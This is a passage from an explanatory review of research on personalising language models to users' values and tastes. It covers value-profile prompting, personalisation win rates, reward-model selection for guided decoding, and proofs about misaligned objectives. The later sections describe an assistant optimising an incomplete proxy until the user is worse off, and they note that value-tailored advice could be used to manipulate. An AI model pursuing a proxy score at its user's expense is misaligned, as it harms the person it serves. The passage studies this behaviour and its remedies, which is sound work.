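*PRISM-X* and the Arena study measured which answers people like, but *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tested whether answers can reflect people's values. It used the questionnaire scores of 152 Americans on 19 of Schwartz's values, and requests for advice in which two values conflict. For each request, a language model first rates how relevant each value v is, and the system then calculates

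priority = u_v × r_v

where u_v is how much the person cares about the value compared with their own average, and r_v is its relevance (0, 0.5 or 1). Say Marta asks about moving to Porto, and her scores are 1.2 for benevolence, 0.4 for security and −0.3 for self-direction. If their relevance is 1, 1 and 0.5, their priorities are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.15. The system tells the assistant to emphasise the top two, benevolence and security, and to give less weight to self-direction.

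| Personal information used | Rank correlation with the person's values | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Relevant values only | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values, plus fine-tuning for each value | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Giving the model the whole profile worked less well than picking out the few values that mattered for the request. An assistant can therefore have an accurate picture of someone and still use it poorly.

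These correlations come from a language model's ratings of how strongly each answer expressed each value. Human readers noticed a much smaller change. When the prompt named the relevant values, they rated those values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale. They did not rate the fine-tuned answers for values. They did rate their logic, and saw less damage than the automatic judge did, giving the fine-tuned answers 3.88 and the unpersonalised ones 4.10.

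The method worked least well for people who care most about power, status or achievement, perhaps because language models tend to favour care for others. The 152 people in the study weren't asked whether the answers helped them. The paper warns that advice that fits Marta's values may also persuade her more easily, and someone trying to sell her something could take advantage of this.

### Why the results differ

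*PRISM-X* and the Arena study both report how often users would prefer an answer based on their own tastes to one based on everyone's. Their most comparable figures are 53% and 62%, respectively. Much of the gap probably comes from the Arena study's ideal conditions, in which the system has exact information about each user's tastes and chooses from ten finished answers.

Choosing among several answers helps even when they all come from the same model, because the model writes a different answer each time. With ten answers from Gemini alone, a system given the user's tastes achieved about two thirds of the gain it got with ten different models. An assistant that writes a single answer can't make this choice. When the system had to pick a model in advance using learned tastes, its predicted win rate was only 53–54%. That rate is against Gemini, so it isn't directly comparable with the *PRISM-X*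 figure.

The 68% win rate from telling Gemini the user's tastes is harder to dismiss, because Gemini wrote only one answer per request. But the researchers used the same estimated tastes to write the instructions and to score the results. If a simulated user liked links, Gemini was told to include them and its answer scored higher for having them, whether or not they worked. A real user might find the extra links useless. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and if they had no value, the win rate would be 61%.

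Style is also easier to adjust than the substance of advice. An instruction like "use a table" leaves little to interpret, while "she values benevolence" could support either moving to Porto or staying in a job that pays for her father's care. But in *PRISM-X*, the tuned models' advantage was about the same when people discussed their values as when they talked about anything they liked, so the subject of conversation doesn't seem to explain the small gain.

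The live judgments are currently better evidence than the Arena estimates of what users gain from personalisation, at least with small models and a few dozen ratings. The Arena estimates suggest much larger gains are possible if people's tastes are stable. A blind test in which real users judge a frontier model's answers, with and without instructions about their style, would show how much of the predicted benefit is real.

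### When a good reward model is a poor guide

A reward model can be good at ranking finished answers but bad at helping to write one. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied this problem in reward-guided decoding, which avoids the cost of retraining a language model for every user. At each step, the system considers the most likely next words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words) and picks the one with the highest combined score:

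score = language model's score for the word + w × r(answer so far + the word)

Here r is the reward model's score, and w sets how much influence it has. But reward models usually learn from complete answers. A model that has learned that Marta prefers short drafts can easily compare a finished draft of 50 words with one of 200. After five words, though, every draft is short, so her preference doesn't help the model score one possible next word above another.

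Rezk and colleagues therefore measured policy accuracy, how often the scoring rule used during writing gives a higher score to the answer the person preferred. They ranked several personalisation methods by reward accuracy and by policy accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.08–0.31 on summaries of Reddit posts and 0.17–0.29 on PRISM. Ignoring ties, the Reddit figures mean that the method with the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy in only 54–66% of pairs of methods.

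On the Reddit summaries, one method that trained a small network for each user had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50–55%. Another, LoRE, which gives each user their own mix of shared reward models, scored 83% and 81%. High reward accuracy can therefore carry over to writing, but a developer can't assume that it will. The correlations are also imprecise because each comparison includes fewer than a dozen methods.

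Policy accuracy still doesn't show whether the system writes what a person wants. To test this, the researchers had it write titles for scientists' abstracts and compared them with the scientists' own titles. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points scored almost the same on a measure of shared words (45.9–46.0 out of 100). Putting relevant examples from the same scientist in the prompt, without a reward model, scored 48.9.

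A title depends heavily on the abstract, so this task leaves less room for personal taste than writing a personal letter would. It still shows the danger of evaluating titles with the same reward model that guided them. For one method, the reward model scored the guided titles above the unguided ones at least 99.8% of the time, even though the guided titles were slightly less like the authors' own.

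Ma and colleagues found a similarly weak link when they used reward models to choose the best of several answers or to train a language model. Reward models' rankings on earlier personalised benchmarks correlated at 0.03–0.14 with the quality of the resulting answers. Rankings on their own benchmark correlated at 0.26–0.37, so a test closer to the final task can help developers choose a reward model, though it still leaves most of the differences in quality unexplained.

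### What happens when an assistant pursues an incomplete model

A user model that works well for small decisions can do harm if an assistant pushes it too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed an AI whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about. One of their examples has four such things, each equally valuable, and limited resources:

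value to the person = a + b + c + d, where a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100

Let a be how cheap Marta's journeys are, b how short they are, c how much time she spends with her father, and d how much rest she gets. None of these can fall below zero. Her assistant has learned only about a and b. The table shows one path it might take as it improves her travel plans.

| Stage | Cheap | Short | Father | Rest | Assistant's score (a + b) | Value to Marta |
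|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| As far as possible | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the assistant helps, because Marta gains more from cheaper and shorter trips than she loses in time and rest. Later, its score keeps rising while she becomes worse off. For example, it might book the cheapest, fastest flights at dawn and bring her home before dinner.

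The floor at zero limits her loss here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can have no limit when two conditions hold. First, at least one thing missing from the objective must be able to get bad enough. Second, for any level of value, a large enough change to the world in any direction must either be impossible or leave the person below that level. This is typical when each further improvement brings less benefit or uses more resources.

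Their second condition can fail. If Marta cared equally about only two things, and gaining a point of one always meant losing exactly one point of the other, her assistant could keep trading them without making her worse off. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Someone using a chatbot can usually ignore a bad suggestion, so the theory fits best when an assistant acts repeatedly on its own.

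Covering everything Marta cares about would not fully solve the problem. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a simplified objective can depend on everything a person values and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that such objectives can do harm by getting the trade-offs wrong. In the example above, suppose the assistant includes all four things but weights them 7, 7, 1 and 1. Its best plan is then also 7, 7, 1 and 1, which is worth 16 to Marta, no more than the plan she started with.

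High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the AI will serve the user well either. In one of Cross and colleagues' examples, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible combinations. It values three of them correctly but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains crash. With a million combinations, it could value 999,999 correctly and still choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that such errors are possible but don't estimate how likely training is to produce them.

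### Updating the model and limiting optimisation

One of several remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the assistant to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. If it kept both Marta's time with her father and her rest at 6, it could raise a and b to about 3.7 each, for a total value of 19.5. But it would have to protect things it may not know she cares about.

Another remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. In the example, the benefit per unit of resources is 1/(2s) for something at level s. At the start, this is 0.25 for making her journeys cheaper or shorter but only 0.08 for rest or time with her father, so the assistant is right to work on her journeys. When all four reach 5, the benefits are equal and the assistant should stop. If it carries on and her time with her father falls to 4, the objective should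 be updated to include time with him.

This works only if the assistant wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often the updates come. An assistant that books one trip and asks how it went, rather than booking a year of non-refundable flights, gives Marta the chance to say that she hardly saw her father. Combining updates with a ban on side effects works even better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the combination eventually reaches the best possible outcome, which is 20 in the example, provided that the person can keep identifying what matters most and least.

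Limiting optimisation is useful when nobody knows what the model has left out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals of this kind, and Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, which pick at random from the options that score in, say, the top 10%. Marta's assistant might book a good itinerary instead of the highest-scoring one, which is more likely to have scored well because of an error in the assistant's model of her. If the model were right, she would sometimes pay a little more or travel a little longer than she had to.
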